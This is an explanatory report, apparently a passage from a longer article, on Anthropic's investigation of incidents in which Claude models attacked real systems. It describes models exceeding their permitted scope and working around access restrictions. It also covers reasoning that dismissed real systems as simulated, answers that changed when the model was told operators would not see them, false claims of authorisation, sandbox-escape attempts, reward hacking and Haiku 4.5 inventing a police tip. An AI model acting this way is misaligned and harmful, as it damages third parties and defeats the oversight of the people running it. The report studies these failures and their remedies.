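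Anthropic then used the two-stage screening described earlier to search about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to security and the logs of subagents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

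Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the scan, but four cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of how many incidents it would miss. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it ran the scan. The result is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker evidence that there were no others.

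### Why the first explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been misinformed about the internet connection, and in their written reasoning they often described the real systems as part of a simulation. The research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases.

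By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Two different causes can produce the same trace. A model may attack a system because it has concluded that the system is simulated. Or it may already be committed to finishing the task and write that the system is simulated to justify the next step. If the belief caused the attack, strong evidence that the system is real should change what the model does.

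Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the run, one at a time and without the history, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of steps. It had described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and had not addressed the question in 27%.

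The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had been asked whether the evidence was real and the model in the run had not. That difference could explain the steps in which the model ignored the question, but it doesn't easily explain the 72% of steps in which the model took a position, usually the wrong one. The gap was smaller for the research model. In its reasoning, the model judged 31% of the evidence to be real while it was actively trying to find out, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

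### What follow-up questions added

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, the highest share at any point sampled. The share fell to about 15% by step 250 and was near zero when the model published the software at around step 1,400. The model therefore seems to have recognised the risk when it decided to publish but not later, while evidence that it was not in a simulation was growing.

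The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When Anthropic described the reply as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, it admitted possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It agreed in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also claimed to be authorised to access the system. When the investigators then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it always admitted that its actions were not permitted.

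That concession may not reflect what the model had in mind before it was asked, because a pointed question can lead a model to think about permission for the first time. Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the answers considerably. Still, the answers showed that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission once somebody raised the subject. In reruns without a question, the model raised ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

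### What resampling added

Anthropic used resampling to test how the models responded when the evidence changed. Investigators returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which the model noted that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without the added evidence.

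This is the strongest evidence against the first explanation. If a mistaken belief had been driving Mythos 5, weakening that belief should have made the model act less often. As the table shows, the model did respond when the investigators removed all doubt. The middle column lists edits that had little effect on each model's behaviour.

| Model | Edit with little effect | Edit with a strong effect |
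|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More evidence that the systems were real | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet. The model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years. The model acted on its system in 67% of continuations instead of 69% | A notice that access was not permitted (23%, nearly all of it just reading), or a firm note from the operator (0%) |
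| Research model | A neutral sentence added to its reasoning. It backed off in 14% of continuations instead of 5.5% | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the system was real. It backed off in 100% |

The same open connection had exposed three somewhat different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 lacked information about what it was permitted to do, so a clearer prompt would probably have prevented its attack. More proof that the company was real would not have prevented it, because the model already had that information.

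The research model's result also makes the July report less reassuring. When the investigators restarted the model from the point where it had originally recognised the company and stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original run had been lucky. If every ten further actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if a model that fails to stop once is likely to fail again, it could go on much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

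The investigators got far better results when they added an instruction saying that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns of its target going offline every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a misconfigured harness kept it in the exercise.

In another experiment, the investigators measured how long a reminder's effect lasts. They inserted a user message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, it stopped in 90% of continuations. The figure fell to 55% with one turn of the model's own work in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents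 it studied in depth.

The refund agent's rule about checking payments is in its opening instructions, which are several turns old by the time a payment times out. If the momentum effect carries over to ordinary agents like this one, the harness should repeat the rule right after the word "timeout", so that the model reads it last.

These experiments relied partly on simulated tool replies, and every restart kept the earlier part of the transcript, including anything the model had already done wrong. The differences between edited and unedited continuations are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

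### What interpretability added

Anthropic used two tools from interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal activity directly. One turns the activity at a given point into a plain-English description, and the other measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 steps. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. The second tool picked up words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" slightly more often in passages about the simulation than in comparable passages (11.6% versus 8.2%). Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it didn't write down.

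These findings support it only weakly. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text the model is writing. Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive on their own. They mattered mainly because they agreed with the answers to the follow-up questions, and the case against the first explanation does not depend on them.

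Anthropic's researchers say they still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since written reasoning misled them in July. Resampling seems a better guide to what made a model act, because it doesn't depend on the model's own account.

### Why no single root cause emerged

The two failings in the revised explanation are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic then looked for their origin in training and found no single cause.

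The incidents had several causes. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the lack of isolation alone didn't make a model attack anyone, and a clear statement of scope or a working way for the model to give up might have stopped some of the runs. Anthropic had also trained the four models months apart and on different mixtures of tasks.

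Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, so a misconfigured connection can't fully explain this kind of behaviour.

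Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes that Anthropic examined. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't rewarding them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Some of those tasks were faulty and couldn't be solved as intended. The model was right that its surroundings were simulated, but it may have learned to assume the same elsewhere.

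Anthropic also regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of them with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. The version without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, the company resumed training from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training, with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the training helps, but it doesn't explain why the tendency arose or why it was so strong in Mythos 5.

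Another possible cause is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this model attacked the simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of eight regular Claude models did. Flawed training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment can't show how much of the behaviour in Mythos 5 came from such training.

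### Changes to tests, environments and training

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before restarting, it moved high-risk exercises into stronger isolation and added software that blocks an attempt to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic now requires organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run exercises without internet access by default, check the isolation before each evaluation and confirm that the exercise can be solved. The last requirement responds to the incidents, in which most of the models went looking elsewhere after they failed to reach or solve their intended target.

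The prompt must also use instructions to say what is in scope. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies when the environment is faulty. If a model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it has to work out what else is false, and it may decide that the internet isn't real.

Anthropic has been repairing or removing training environments that reward cheating and adding more in which the right answer is to stop. Some of this work began before the incidents. During a month-long freeze in April, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but some of the others did not.

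### How newer models behaved in replications

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and added them to the tests it runs before every release. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lies outside the permitted scope. In another, a model doing ordinary programming work can't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
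|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but, in the exercise, somewhat worse than two older models. This looks more like one unusually bad model, Mythos 5, than steady progress. Opus 4.7 did fairly well here, at 22%, even though it had attacked a real company.

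The rates are hard to interpret. An automated auditor runs the exercise and tries to provoke harmful behaviour, which probably makes such behaviour more common than it would be in a fixed environment. The new models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was correct in this case. The test can't show whether such a model would be harmless in a real system or would make the same mistake as Mythos 5 if that system looked artificial.

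Anthropic also had the newer models continue the original transcripts. From the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of single-turn continuations, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in 100%. But from the point where the research model turned to unrelated systems, Opus 5 almost never held back. A correction that works in one incident may therefore fail in another, so engineers have to test it on each.

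### A false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a software flaw or worked around access restrictions. The company considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents and says they had little real-world effect.

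The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

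*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms in general. That gap doesn't fully excuse the model, because it made up a sighting to fill in the tip form.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

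The scan of 481 million transcripts had ended before then. Its result still stands, because Anthropic had reported only that it found no other case as severe as the four incidents. But readers could easily have concluded that nothing else had gone wrong. A company that publishes the result of such a search should also report any less severe cases it found.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This resembles the recklessness in the four incidents, but with much lower stakes. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this behaviour less common. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) confirms that the company has also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations.

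### METR's outside assessments

Nearly everything known about the causes of the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models were responsible. Anthropic therefore signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It promised METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published its findings on the incidents.

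METR has published other assessments of Anthropic, separate from that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

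Two further assessments, from November, concern the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more non-public material. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

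If the same happens with the incidents, readers will learn whether METR agrees with Anthropic but may not be able to check METR's reasons. They can at least examine the most serious run themselves, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript.
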